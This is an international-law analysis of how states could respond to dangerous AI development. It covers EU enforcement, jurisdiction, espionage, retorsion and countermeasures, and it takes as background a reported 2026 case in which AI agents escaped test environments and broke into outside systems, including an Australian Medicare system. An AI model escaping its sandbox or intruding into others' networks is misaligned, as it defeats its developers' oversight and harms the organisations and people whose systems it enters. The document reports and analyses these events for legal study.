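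The Commission's first inquiries reportedly concern the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, because agents at both companies escaped from test environments in the summer and hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to AI developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

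On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, there was no formal investigation under the Act and no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic.

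The Act may not cover models that escape during testing, the issue raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the two incidents are outside the Commission's authority. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports the opposing argument that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

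The Commission could also argue that an agent that hacks a real company is being tested "in real world conditions", which the Act's exemption does not cover. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agent to break in anywhere. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could tie the lapse to a model already on sale in Europe, because the provider would then have continuing duties to assess and reduce the model's risks.

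Australia is less free to exclude OpenAI, because its 2005 free trade agreement with the United States contains commitments on services and government purchasing. However, that agreement's security exception covers measures a party "considers necessary" and, unlike the GATT's, doesn't limit them to listed situations. Australia could probably rely on the exception to keep OpenAI's agents off sensitive government networks, but less convincingly to ban the company's ordinary chatbot.

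### Jurisdiction over a foreign company

International law gives states more freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad than to enforce those laws there. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. In the leading case that followed, the ICJ's predecessor allowed Turkey to prosecute the French officer on watch because the effects of his conduct had occurred on a Turkish ship. But the court also stated that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

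Australia can therefore apply its criminal law to the Medicare intrusion, since the agent entered an Australian system, even if everyone responsible was in California. Prosecutors would still have to prove whatever intention Australian law requires. Australian police could not search OpenAI's offices, and would need American cooperation to obtain evidence or extradite a suspect. Australia could fine the company and collect the money from its Australian assets, or make compliance a condition of doing business in Australia.

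In the training case, nothing has happened on the complaining state's territory. That state could cite the effects it expects, or the principle that a state may punish certain conduct abroad that threatens its security, such as forging its currency. Both grounds would be controversial for a training run that is legal where it takes place. Regulating the company's local sales would be legally safer, because the company could avoid the rules by leaving the market.

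The American chip rule reaches further, since it can apply when one foreign company transfers a chip to another outside the United States. Building the chip into a foreign product does not avoid the rule, because it sets no minimum share of American content.

The United States provoked a similar dispute in 1982, when it tried to stop foreign companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality and do not give a state jurisdiction over the people who hold them. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in The Hague to deliver its equipment anyway, and Washington withdrew the controls in November 1982. China makes essentially the same objection as the European Community when it complains about "long-arm jurisdiction".

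Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". If the United States only refuses to sell them more American chips, it is acting within its own jurisdiction, and the refusal is lawful if trade law permits it. Fining a Malaysian company for renting out chips in Malaysia is harder to justify.

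Domestic law is much less useful if the host state runs the project itself. State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging another's governmental acts, and a defence laboratory's research would normally count as such an act. Ordering a foreign ministry to hand over its test results under threat of a fine could itself breach international law.

### When pressure becomes intervention

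China's charge of "economic coercion" raises the question of whether withholding trade can violate the ban on intervention. *Nicaragua* is the best precedent for the United States. Washington wanted Nicaragua to change its policies, and had cut off aid, reduced the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent and finally stopped all trade. The ICJ said it could not regard these measures as a breach of the customary ban. The court gave almost no reasons, but chip controls on a large economy are milder pressure than a total embargo on a small one.

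Many governments disagree with such a permissive rule. In a 1970 declaration, the General Assembly condemned economic measures that coerce a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights, and it still adopts resolutions against unilateral sanctions despite Western opposition. But those resolutions do not bind states, and it is hard to show a general custom against sanctions when so many countries use them.

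A state's measures against a foreign AI project are more likely to be lawful if it only wants to stop contributing to the danger. A government that refuses to sell chips for an unsafe training run is deciding how others may use its own products. If it threatens to ruin the host country's economy unless that country abandons all advanced AI, it is trying to dictate that country's technology policy, which is much closer to the coercion described in *Nicaragua*.

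Whether pressure counts as intervention also depends on what the state applying it demands, because intervention concerns only choices that a state is free to make. If the host state has a legal duty to assess the risk and notify its neighbours, pressure to comply with that duty is not intervention. If the duty does not cover AI, the state applying the pressure would have to argue that its measures were not coercive.

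### Spying on an AI project

Governments worried about a foreign laboratory will want to see its test results, and the host state may refuse to share them. No general treaty prohibits peacetime espionage. Almost every government both spies and punishes foreign spies, so there is little basis for either a customary ban on spying or a customary right to do it.

Spying can still be unlawful because of the method used, as the Tallinn experts concluded about cyber espionage. A government may buy satellite images of a data centre or study how much electricity it uses. Bugging an embassy violates diplomatic law. Sending an officer to recruit one of the laboratory's engineers exercises state functions on foreign soil without consent, which many lawyers consider a breach of sovereignty. States would disagree about hacking the laboratory from abroad, as they would about a state-run Medicare intrusion.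 The African Union would call it unlawful, and Britain would probably not.

The ICJ had a chance to clarify part of the law after Australian officers raided a Canberra office in December 2013 and seized papers belonging to a lawyer for East Timor. In a separate arbitration, East Timor was accusing Australia of bugging East Timorese government offices during oil and gas negotiations. In 2014, the Court ordered Australia not to interfere with East Timor's communications with its lawyers, but the case ended in 2015 without a judgment, after Australia returned the papers.

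The purpose of the spying may also matter. In 2015, G20 leaders agreed that no country should use computers to steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies. This is a political commitment, but it makes copying a laboratory's model weights for a domestic competitor harder to defend than reading its safety tests. Copying the weights could also increase the danger by giving more people access to the model.

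Evidence from an unlawful operation might still be useful in court. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain obtained mines by illegally sweeping Albanian waters, and the ICJ did not exclude them as evidence. But while states tolerate intelligence gathering, that tolerance does not extend to sabotage, which includes deleting a model or disrupting its training.

### A host state with its own chips and capital

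Retorsion works best against a country that depends on what others can withhold. If the company in the training case rents its computers abroad, the state that hosts them can order the data centre to cut off the company's access, which could stop the run within hours. The Netherlands expressly regards cutting off access to servers on its territory as retorsion, unless a treaty guarantees that access.

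If the chips are already in the host state, export controls come too late to affect the current training run. They can make the next one slower or more expensive, especially if the countries that make chipmaking equipment act together. But some hardware gets past the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that much power would be enough for about a million H100s.

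The November rule has had some effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled. The firm also expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and use foreign data centres only to run finished models. Foreign governments would then be less able to see or interrupt the most dangerous stage of development.

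Market exclusion has a similar weakness. The prospect of losing European customers matters to OpenAI, but much less to a company that can survive on domestic sales, and hardly at all to a defence laboratory that sells nothing. A powerful host state can also retaliate, as China has done by restricting rare earth exports. Australia would find it especially hard to pressure the United States, because American companies make the leading AI chips and Australia depends on American military protection.

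Retorsion can hinder a reckless project but probably cannot stop it if the host state has its own chips, money and customers. It may still persuade an undecided government, particularly if the demand is modest. A host state that would never abandon its leading AI company might let foreign experts inspect the test results in exchange for continued chip supplies.

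## Countermeasures by the injured state

When lawful pressure fails, a government may want to breach an obligation to the host state, for example by suspending part of a treaty. It can justify this as a countermeasure if the host state broke international law first. The International Law Commission recognised that powerful states could abuse countermeasures, so Articles 49 to 53 of its Articles on State Responsibility set strict conditions on their use.

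Most governments accept that an injured state may take countermeasures, but they agree less about the conditions. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) reports that while the Commission was drafting these conditions, the United States called everything beyond necessity and proportionality "far from clear". Brazil went further in 2021 and questioned whether the right itself is part of customary law, in a statement included among the national positions in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*.

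### The Air Services award

The leading case is the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), between France and the United States. A 1946 treaty and later notes between the two countries let American carriers fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978, Pan American resumed the route and moved its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London, which France considered a breach of the treaty. On 3 May, French police surrounded the plane in Paris and sent it back with the passengers still on board.

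The United States asked for arbitration. Its aviation regulator also ordered Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan American out. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, so the order never took effect.

In *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*, the arbitrators held that Pan American could change aircraft in London and that the American order was a lawful response. Banning the Los Angeles flights would have cost the French side rather more than Pan American was losing. But the arbitrators also considered the principle at stake, because the United States had similar aviation agreements with many other countries, and so the order did not seem "clearly disproportionate" to them. They admitted that this was only a rough estimate, and one of the three, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about it.

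The arbitrators also rejected the idea that a state must wait for negotiations to fail before taking countermeasures. They urged moderation and described a countermeasure as "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

### A breach that really happened

A countermeasure requires an actual breach, and an honest mistake is not enough. In October 1914, while Germany and Portugal were still at peace, a German party crossed into Portuguese Angola. An incompetent interpreter caused a misunderstanding at the fort of Naulilaa, and Portuguese soldiers killed a German official and two officers. German troops then destroyed several Portuguese forts. Arbitrators held in 1928 that Portugal had done nothing unlawful, so Germany had no breach to respond to. Germany had also made no demand first, and its response was out of all proportion.

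A state may even lose because the tribunal cannot rule on the breach that prompted the countermeasure. In 2002, Mexico taxed soft drinks that contained sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American makers of corn syrup. When they sued, Mexico said the tax was a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American trade agreement, NAFTA. One tribunal rejected this defence because it had no jurisdiction over the United States and so could not decide whether it had broken the agreement (*Corn Products*, 2008, printed with the Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures*). A government could have the same problem if an AI company sued it over a countermeasure.

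A state that takes countermeasures has to prove the breach. International courts often require clear and convincing evidence, CCDCOE notes, though the standard is unsettled. Canada's position is that the state needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the other state is responsible. That may be a sensible rule for deciding when to act, but under the Commission's approach, a government that acts on reasonable grounds but turns out to be wrong has still broken the law. Its good faith might, at most, count in mitigation. Norway suggests that a state in doubt about attribution may do better to use retorsion.

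A state also cannot take countermeasures in advance. Austria holds that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting "logic bombs", malicious code that waits for a trigger, in another state's networks before that state has done anything wrong. Britain accepts that a series of brief cyber operations can together amount to one wrongful act, and Dias thinks a victim might be allowed to respond to such a series before the next operation. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents look like a series, but a private company's intrusions do not together amount to a breach by the United States. Australia would have to show that the United States was continuing to fail to meet a legal duty.

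### Pressure, punishment and direct action

A state may take countermeasures only to make the other state stop its breach and repair the damage. In *Archer Daniels Midland* (2007), the tribunal examined why Mexico had adopted its soft drinks tax and found that the tax was not meant to make the United States comply with its obligations. If ministers tell voters that a measure will make another country suffer, a tribunal could therefore use their statements as evidence that the measure had an unlawful aim.

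A state may sometimes take countermeasures after the breach has ended. The International Law Commission reasoned that otherwise a state could do serious damage, stop, refuse to pay and be immune from countermeasures. Some governments are stricter. Denmark says a victim may take countermeasures only while the other state continues its illegal acts, and France describes their sole purpose as ending the initial violation. This disagreement matters to Australia because the Medicare intrusion is over.

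Lawyers also disagree about whether a state may fix the problem itself instead of pressing the other state to fix it. Article 49 permits measures taken "in order to induce" compliance. On a narrow reading, a state could suspend a treaty until its neighbour shut down a hostile server, but could not disable the server. Dias argues that direct action can be a form of inducement, and some governments' examples support her. The Netherlands mentions shutting down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack, and Norway mentions disrupting a state's ability to interfere in an election. But both examples concern a state's continuing attack, so they give little support for an operation against a company whose research has not yet affected anyone.

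### Demand, notice and secrecy

Before acting, the injured state must call on the other state to comply. Article 52 also requires it to announce its decision to take countermeasures and to offer negotiations. It can do all this in a single message. The demand needs no special form, and in Dias's view even a general public condemnation may be enough if it covers the breach.

Article 52 allows an injured state to take "urgent countermeasures" that preserve its rights without first announcing them or offering to negotiate. The Commission had in mind assets such as bank deposits, which a government could move out of reach as soon as it received a warning. The injured state must still first call on the other state to comply.

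Governments have applied these rules to cyber operations in different ways:

| Government | Must the victim first demand compliance? | Must it announce the countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, Austria | Yes | Yes, unless the case is urgent |
| Netherlands | Yes, by invoking the other state's responsibility | In principle, unless it must act immediately |
| Italy, Switzerland | Generally, unless it must act immediately | Generally, unless it must act immediately |
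| Costa Rica | Not if this would defeat the measure's purpose | Not if this would defeat the measure's purpose |
| Britain | Not always | Not always, for example when it responds to a covert intrusion |

Britain said in 2018 that the law could not require it to "expose highly sensitive capabilities" by giving notice of countermeasures. In 2021, it said that this exception can also cover the call on the responsible state to comply. Norway would drop advance notice if it might reveal sensitive methods or spoil the countermeasure's effect, and Israel argues that a state that is warned may be able to thwart the operation. Canada is more cautious and says that state practice still has to define the scope of the notice requirement. Australia's 2020 statement does not mention notice or a call to comply.

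Dias counts only five states that would relax the requirement to demand compliance before taking countermeasures: the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. She concludes that the requirement still applies, because changing it would take more state practice and wider agreement. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* supports her conclusion, since in urgent cases it waives only the notice of countermeasures and not the demand.

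The need for secrecy is a much stronger argument against requiring notice of countermeasures than against requiring a demand that the breach stop. A government can make that demand without revealing how it will respond if the breach continues. The demand can also alert a state that does not know it is in breach. A state is especially likely to be unaware of a breach involving AI agents, because even their developer may take weeks to discover what they have done.

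### Proportionality, reversibility and an end date

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. It does not have to resemble the breach, so a state may answer a cyber operation with a trade measure. But a response in the same field is easier to defend, as in *Air Services*, where both sides' measures concerned flights between the same two countries.

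A state can be injured without suffering physical damage. The Czech Republic says the lack of physical damage does not rule out countermeasures, and Denmark does not think a state must suffer actual harm before taking them. The ICJ also considered more than financial loss in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, when it held that diverting the Danube was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

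During the drafting, the United States, Ireland and Japan suggested a more flexible test that would take into account how much pressure was needed to obtain compliance. Under that test, a small breach by a stubborn state could justify a severe response. The Commission disagreed, and held that a measure may be necessary to obtain compliance and still be excessive. Its rule protects small states better, because a powerful government could otherwise raise the pressure until the other side gave in.

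If several measures would be effective, the injured state should also choose one that it can undo. Not every consequence has to be reversible. The state may suspend flights, for example, even though the airline will never recover the lost revenue. Inflicting irreparable damage, however, could amount to punishment.

Under Article 53, the injured state must end the countermeasure as soon as the other state has complied with its duties to stop the breach and make reparation. Under Article 52, it must suspend the countermeasure earlier if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. The Commission reasoned that the injured state can then ask the court for temporary protection. This rule does not apply if the other state takes part in the proceedings in bad faith.

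### Obligations that stay in force

Under Article 50, countermeasures may not violate the ban on the threat or use of force, fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals or any other peremptory norm. The injured state must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and embassies and follow any dispute settlement procedure the two states have agreed.

The ban on force applies even when the target is a private project. In June 2000, Surinamese naval vessels ordered a Canadian company's oil rig to leave waters that both Suriname and Guyana claimed, and warned of consequences if it stayed. Suriname later defended this as a countermeasure. Arbitrators held in 2007 that Suriname had threatened force, which is not allowed as a countermeasure. Stationing a warship outside a coastal data centre would raise the same objection.

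A cyber operation can also count as force, most clearly when it injures people or destroys equipment. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, although no state has formally said so. An operation that only interrupts a computation without damaging the machines would probably not count as force.

The human rights limit is harder to define because the Commission never explained which rights are "fundamental". Dias proposes asking instead whether the measure would break any human rights obligation that binds the acting state. Governments disagree about how far such obligations extend to people abroad, but the limit could matter if an operation against an AI company also cut off a hospital that used the same data centre.

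### The company's property and third countries

States take countermeasures against other states, but a frontier AI project may belong to a company that rents servers in several countries. A countermeasure can harm a company's interests without violating its rights. If a government suspends a trade treaty, for example, companies may lose customers or even go bankrupt. The International Law Commission treated this harm as an unavoidable side effect, and the companies cannot complain unless they have rights of their own.

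Investment treaties may give foreign companies rights of their own. In *Corn Products*, the tribunal held that NAFTA gave investors rights separate from those of their governments, so a countermeasure against the United States could not take them away. In *Archer Daniels Midland*, however, most of the arbitrators held that the same treaty's protections were owed between states. A government that plans to seize an AI company's local assets as a countermeasure should expect the company to sue, and cannot be sure of the result.

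Breaking into the company's computers interferes with the company more directly. A defender of the operation would argue that if a remote operation violates the host state's sovereignty, it breaches an obligation owed to that state, and the company only suffers the consequences. Dias accepts such effects on a private party if the host state is using a private server to commit the wrong, and accepts targeting the company itself if its conduct is attributable to the state.

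In the training case, neither condition is met, because the host state is only tolerating the project. Denmark says countermeasures must be directed at state organs or others whose acts are attributable to the state, but adds that this "does not necessarily exclude" action against a non-state actor. The operation may be lawful if it puts pressure on the host state to do its duty, but it is harder to defend if the government only wants to damage the company.

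Third states have stronger protection. In 1915, a German submarine sank the *Cysne*, a ship from neutral Portugal, under rules that Germany had adopted in reprisal for British conduct. Arbitrators held in 1930 that British breaches did not excuse Germany's act against Portugal. Likewise, if a company in the host state trains its model on rented computers in Malaysia, the host state's breach cannot excuse a violation of Malaysian sovereignty. The injured state would need Malaysia's consent or a separate legal ground.

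The operation can affect third states without breaching their rights. It may pass through cables in other countries without violating any obligation to them, and a foreign customer of the company may suffer only a commercial loss. A foreign owner of the servers has a better case, since its own government may be able to claim on its behalf.

A cyber countermeasure can also spread beyond the host state. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which several governments attributed to the Russian military, hit Ukraine and then spread to companies elsewhere, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. A state that releases similar malware as a countermeasure could owe reparation to every country whose rights it violates, even if its complaint against the host state is justified. It may have a defence if it could not have foreseen an effect, but unforeseeability is hard to claim after NotPetya.

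### Australia suspends a treaty benefit

The 2005 free trade agreement lets American investors buy most Australian businesses without government screening, unless the deal is worth well over a billion Australian dollars. If Australia suspended this benefit for American AI companies, it would screen them at the lower threshold that applies to most other foreign buyers. It would restore the benefit once the United States paid for the investigation of the Medicare intrusion and guaranteed to prevent another.

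On the known facts, Australia cannot justify the countermeasure because it cannot prove that the United States breached an international obligation first. OpenAI's conduct is not attributable to the United States. A claim that the United States breached a duty of due diligence would be weak on knowledge and on the seriousness of the harm, even if that duty is binding, as CCDCOE's *Cyber countermeasures against an enabling State* assumes for the sake of analysis.

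Even if an American agency carried out an intrusion, states could dispute whether it was internationally wrongful. Just Security reports that the United States, Canada and New Zealand have argued that pure cyber espionage is not, whereas Austria thinks it can be. Australia would again have to rely on the test file.

Suppose, though, that documents came to light showing that a federal agency had known in early June that OpenAI's agents were breaking into Australian health systems, and had ignored it. Suppose also that the duty binds the United States and the harm was serious enough. Australia's measure would then meet most of the other conditions:

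- **Target.** Australia would be withholding a benefit that it owes to the United States. AI companies might lose deals, but the agreement does not let American investors take Australia to arbitration, so it would be harder for them to claim rights of their own than it was under NAFTA.
- **Aim.** Compensation and guarantees are proper aims, even though the intrusion is over. On the Danish view, Australia would be too late unless the American failure was continuing. If the United States had paid and only refused to apologise, the Commission thought a countermeasure would very rarely be justified.
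- **Demand and notice.** Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, which is not a demand to the United States. Australia would have to send one, announce the suspension and offer talks. It could not plead urgency, because an investment threshold will still be there in a month.
- **Proportionality.** The investigation probably cost little compared with the deals that screening could delay. *Air Services* lets Australia count the principle that foreign agents should stay out of government systems. A brief suspension for AI companies is defensible on that basis, but one covering every American investor probably is not.
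- **Reversibility and ending.** Australia could restore the threshold in a day, though a buyer might already have walked away from a deal. It would have to do so once the United States had paid and given the guarantees.

Australia would also have to take part in the agreement's own dispute procedure if the United States challenged the suspension. If Australia instead closed government contracts to American suppliers without first obtaining the WTO's authorisation, it could also breach the WTO's procurement agreement, which both countries have joined. The ICJ is unlikely to hear the case, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

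Australia might not need a countermeasure, because the free trade agreement's broad security exception could cover extra screening of AI companies. If it does, the screening would not breach the agreement. Australia would be sensible to make that argument first, since it does not require proving an American breach.

### A remote operation against a training run

In the training case, another government might interrupt the run remotely, without damaging equipment or hurting anyone. Some lawyers doubt that such an operation would always need a legal excuse. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, consider whether the United States could secretly corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They do not advocate doing so, but conclude that carefully designed operations might not violate international law.

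They reason that corrupting data is unlikely to count as force, and they find no rule against cyber sabotage as such. The main remaining obstacle is the ban on coercive intervention. In their view, whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome. It may be coercive if the United States wants to dictate what China does or deprive it of a choice that the law protects.

Their conclusion is hard to extend to the training case. They do not test the operation against a separate rule of sovereignty, which the African Union and France would apply first. Germany excludes minor impairments of function from that rule, but halting a frontier training run would not be minor. Even under the British approach, the operation looks coercive if its purpose is to override the host state's decision to let the training continue. Corrupting the data would also be a poor way to deal with a system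 that its developer already cannot control, because it could make the system less predictable.

A cautious government would therefore assume that it needs an excuse, and would look for a prior breach. Corn and Jensen think a rival's AI development is in most cases not a prohibited intervention, so it would rarely justify countermeasures. The best remaining accusation is that the host state failed to assess the danger to other countries and notify them. If that duty covers AI, a state that should have been notified can call itself injured. The accusation that the host state should have stopped the training is weaker, and until harm occurs, it is also unclear which state is injured.

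Failure to assess, notify and consult is the easier breach to prove, but it is a poor basis for stopping the training run, because stopping the run produces no assessment, notice or consultations. The acting government could promise to let training resume once the host state complies. But the operation can then at most delay the dangerous training. If the host state carries out a proper assessment, notifies and consults its neighbours, and decides to continue, the countermeasure must end.

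If the acting government secretly stops the training run and everyone blames a hardware fault, the host state won't know that it is expected to do anything. The government should therefore demand the assessment first, even if it keeps its method secret. If the run is about to finish, urgency may excuse the government from announcing the operation. A demand might alert the company, which could then copy the model to other servers. But the company might instead disconnect the system from the internet, which would reduce the danger without any operation.

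Proportionality depends on what counts as the injury. Failing to give notice is a small wrong compared with weeks of lost work on a very expensive model. The acting government would answer that the notice was meant to protect its people from a possible catastrophe, and *Air Services* allows it to take the importance of the issue into account. A short interruption that leaves the saved model intact might pass this test, but deleting the model would not, because the acting state could not restore it when the host state complied, and the loss would look like punishment.

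The government would also have to know what else runs on the same machines. Germany warns that cyber countermeasures are especially prone to unwanted side effects and asks states to check such measures thoroughly. It accepts cyber reconnaissance for this purpose only if the reconnaissance itself meets the conditions for a countermeasure. On that view, a government that was not responding to a prior breach of international law could not justify even looking around inside the company's network as a countermeasure.

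If the host state's defence laboratory runs the project on its own computers, the objections about private property and third countries largely do not apply. The acting government would still need to be responding to a prior breach by the host state. If it were wrong about that breach, its operation would itself be an internationally wrongful act, and the host state could demand reparation and take countermeasures.

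## Countermeasures by states that were not injured

If an American company's AI agent wiped the tax records of a small Pacific island state, and the United States had broken international law by letting it happen, the island state could take countermeasures. But it probably has no treaty benefit to withhold that the United States would miss, and no team that could run a cyber operation, so it would want a stronger state to act for it. In the training case, the problem is that there may be no injured state to respond. The project may endanger every country, but it harms none of them in particular until something goes wrong.

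In both situations, another government might consider a countermeasure even though its own state was not injured. Lawyers call this a collective countermeasure, even when one state acts alone. They have argued for decades about whether international law allows collective countermeasures, and the answer depends partly on what the measure is and why the government takes it.

### Helping, acting on request and acting alone

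The safest option is to help the injured state carry out its own countermeasure. In a 2024 paper for Chatham House, Dias accepts such help if it does not breach international law. A friendly government could pay the island state's lawyers, trace the agent's servers or supply software. If the island state's countermeasure is lawful, the helper is not assisting a wrongful act. But if the helper broke into an American server to prepare the operation, it might need its own legal excuse. Canada said in 2022 that states may give assistance on request, but that the injured state alone decides how to respond.

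The island state might also borrow another state's cyber unit. Under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if one state places an organ at another's disposal to exercise the borrowing state's public powers, the organ's conduct is attributed to the borrowing state. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the unit must work under the borrowing state's exclusive direction. The island state could then run the operation as its own, but not if the unit's commanders at home still chose the targets.

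A government goes further if it breaks its own obligations to the wrongdoer at the victim's request. For instance, a larger neighbour might suspend part of its aviation agreement with the United States because the island state asked it to. A government goes further still if it acts in the general interest, without any request, because the wrongdoer has breached an obligation owed to all states.

Governments use "collective" both for countermeasures that defend a general interest and for those taken at an injured state's request, and Delerue finds in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that they often confuse the two. The difference matters for AI incidents because an intrusion into one government's computers normally affects only that government's rights. Other states would then have no general interest to defend and could act only on request, if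 at all.

### What the Articles leave open

Article 48 lets an uninjured state invoke another state's responsibility if the breached obligation protects the collective interest of a group that includes the uninjured state, such as the parties to a human rights treaty. An uninjured state can also do so if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*). The ICJ gave the classic examples of *erga omnes* obligations in *Barcelona Traction* in 1970: the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

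Under Article 48, the uninjured state may demand that the breach stop, that the responsible state guarantee not to repeat it, and that the victims receive reparation, but the article does not mention countermeasures. Article 54 preserves the right of the same states to take "lawful measures" to obtain these things. Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that a justified countermeasure is lawful and so counts as a lawful measure. Opponents say the phrase covers only acts that were lawful to begin with, such as retorsion.

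The International Law Commission chose the ambiguous wording after abandoning a more permissive draft. The draft, from August 2000, would have let states with a legal interest in the obligation take countermeasures at an injured state's request. It would also have let any state take them in response to the most serious breaches of obligations owed to everyone. Many governments objected that this had no basis in existing law and would be destabilising. In 2001, the Commission called such countermeasures "controversial" and the practice "embryonic", and left the question to the future development of the law.

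The examples in the International Law Commission's commentary show why it hesitated to endorse such countermeasures. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States immediately suspended the Polish airline's landing rights, despite an aviation agreement between the two countries. In 1998, Britain wanted to stop Yugoslav flights because of the repression in Kosovo. It first planned to give the year's notice that its treaty required, but then stopped the flights immediately, saying that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds". That wording suggests Britain was not confident of its legal right to do so.

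### What the ICJ has decided

The ICJ came closest to answering the question in *Nicaragua*. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua. The Court rejected this argument, then considered whether the American acts might be countermeasures. It held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures by the three alleged victims, but "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State".

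The Nicaragua judgment is strong authority against a state that intervenes uninvited in another state's dispute, but weaker authority against other kinds of collective countermeasure. The American acts included the use of force, which no countermeasure may involve. Delerue recounts that James Crawford, the Commission's last special rapporteur on state responsibility, thought the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked for help. The Court also did not consider whether Nicaragua had breached an obligation owed to all states.

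More recent judgments have made it easier for uninjured states to sue. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, lived in Senegal for years without facing trial for torture. Belgium took Senegal to the ICJ, which held in 2012 that every party to the UN torture convention has a common interest in compliance and may bring a claim. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether Belgium had a special interest in the case. In 2022, the Court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, although the refugees had fled mainly to Bangladesh and The Gambia is on another continent.

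The Court decided only who may bring a claim, and letting every party to a treaty sue is consistent with reserving countermeasures for the injured state. Belgium had to prove Senegal's breach to independent judges before Senegal had to act, whereas a government that takes countermeasures acts on its own view of the facts, and the target may have no court in which to challenge it. Supporters of collective countermeasures can still argue that a right to demand an end to torture or genocide is worth little without a way to enforce it.

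The two cases are also of little practical help with AI, because Belgium and The Gambia could rely on treaty clauses that gave the ICJ jurisdiction. No treaty limits frontier training, so a government worried about a training run abroad would need another basis for suing the host state.

### The positions on cyber operations

Governments returned to the question in 2019 because of cyber operations. In spring 2007, three weeks of attacks had flooded Estonian government, bank and media websites with traffic until many stopped working, and Estonia blamed Russia. The attacks probably fell short of an armed attack, so Estonia's allies could not have relied on collective self-defence.

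In May 2019, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said her country was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the injured state. In September, France answered that "collective counter-measures are not authorised", and repeated this in 2021. Canada said in 2022 that it had considered the idea but did not yet see enough state practice or legal conviction to support it. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* collects these and most of the other statements on the question.

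Estonia and France disagreed less in 2019 than it appears, because Kaljulaid seems to have been asking for the law to change. By 2021, Estonia was saying that, under existing law, countermeasures "can be either individual or collective".

New Zealand has moved in the same direction. In 2020 it was "open to the proposition" that a victim state could ask others to join its countermeasures. Its *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) now states that victims "are able to request assistance" of this kind in limited circumstances. The change was deliberate, since the foreign ministry's announcement, *New Zealand's updated position statement* (2025), lists collective countermeasures among the three subjects revised.

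The governments that have addressed the question divide as follows:

| Government | May a state act at the victim's request? | May a state act in the general interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland (2023) | Apparently | Yes, in limited circumstances |
| Estonia (2021) | Yes | Not addressed |
| New Zealand (2025) | Yes, in limited circumstances | Not addressed |
| Poland (2022) | Not addressed | Yes, in particular against breaches of peremptory norms |
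| Austria (2024) | Not as a separate ground | Yes, especially if the victim has asked for help |
| Colombia (2025) | Not addressed | Yes |
| Denmark (2023) | Possibly | Possibly |
| Britain (2022) | Open to discussion | Not addressed |
| Canada (2022) | Not on present evidence | Not addressed |
| France (2019) | No | Not addressed separately |

Several of these texts are hard to interpret. Denmark considers the question unsettled, but says that a state injured by a breach of an obligation owed to everyone may be able to ask others to join in countermeasures. This could mean that both a breach of that kind and a request from the injured state are necessary, as in the first part of the Commission's abandoned draft, or that either is enough. Ireland refers to "third party or collective countermeasures" without explaining whether these are the same thing. Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman,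 said only that states could consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" a victim's call for a collective response.

The African Union's common position of 2024 does not discuss countermeasures, and the European Union's declaration of the same year does not say whether uninjured states may take them. Thailand (2025) recognises only the injured state's right, and wants it used as a last resort after peaceful efforts have failed. South Korea's position, published the same month as Thailand's, accepts countermeasures as a protection for injured states, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. An analysis by Shin (2025), in *National Position of the Republic of Korea*, mentions no Korean view on countermeasures by other states. China's 2026 paper on cyber governance does not mention countermeasures.

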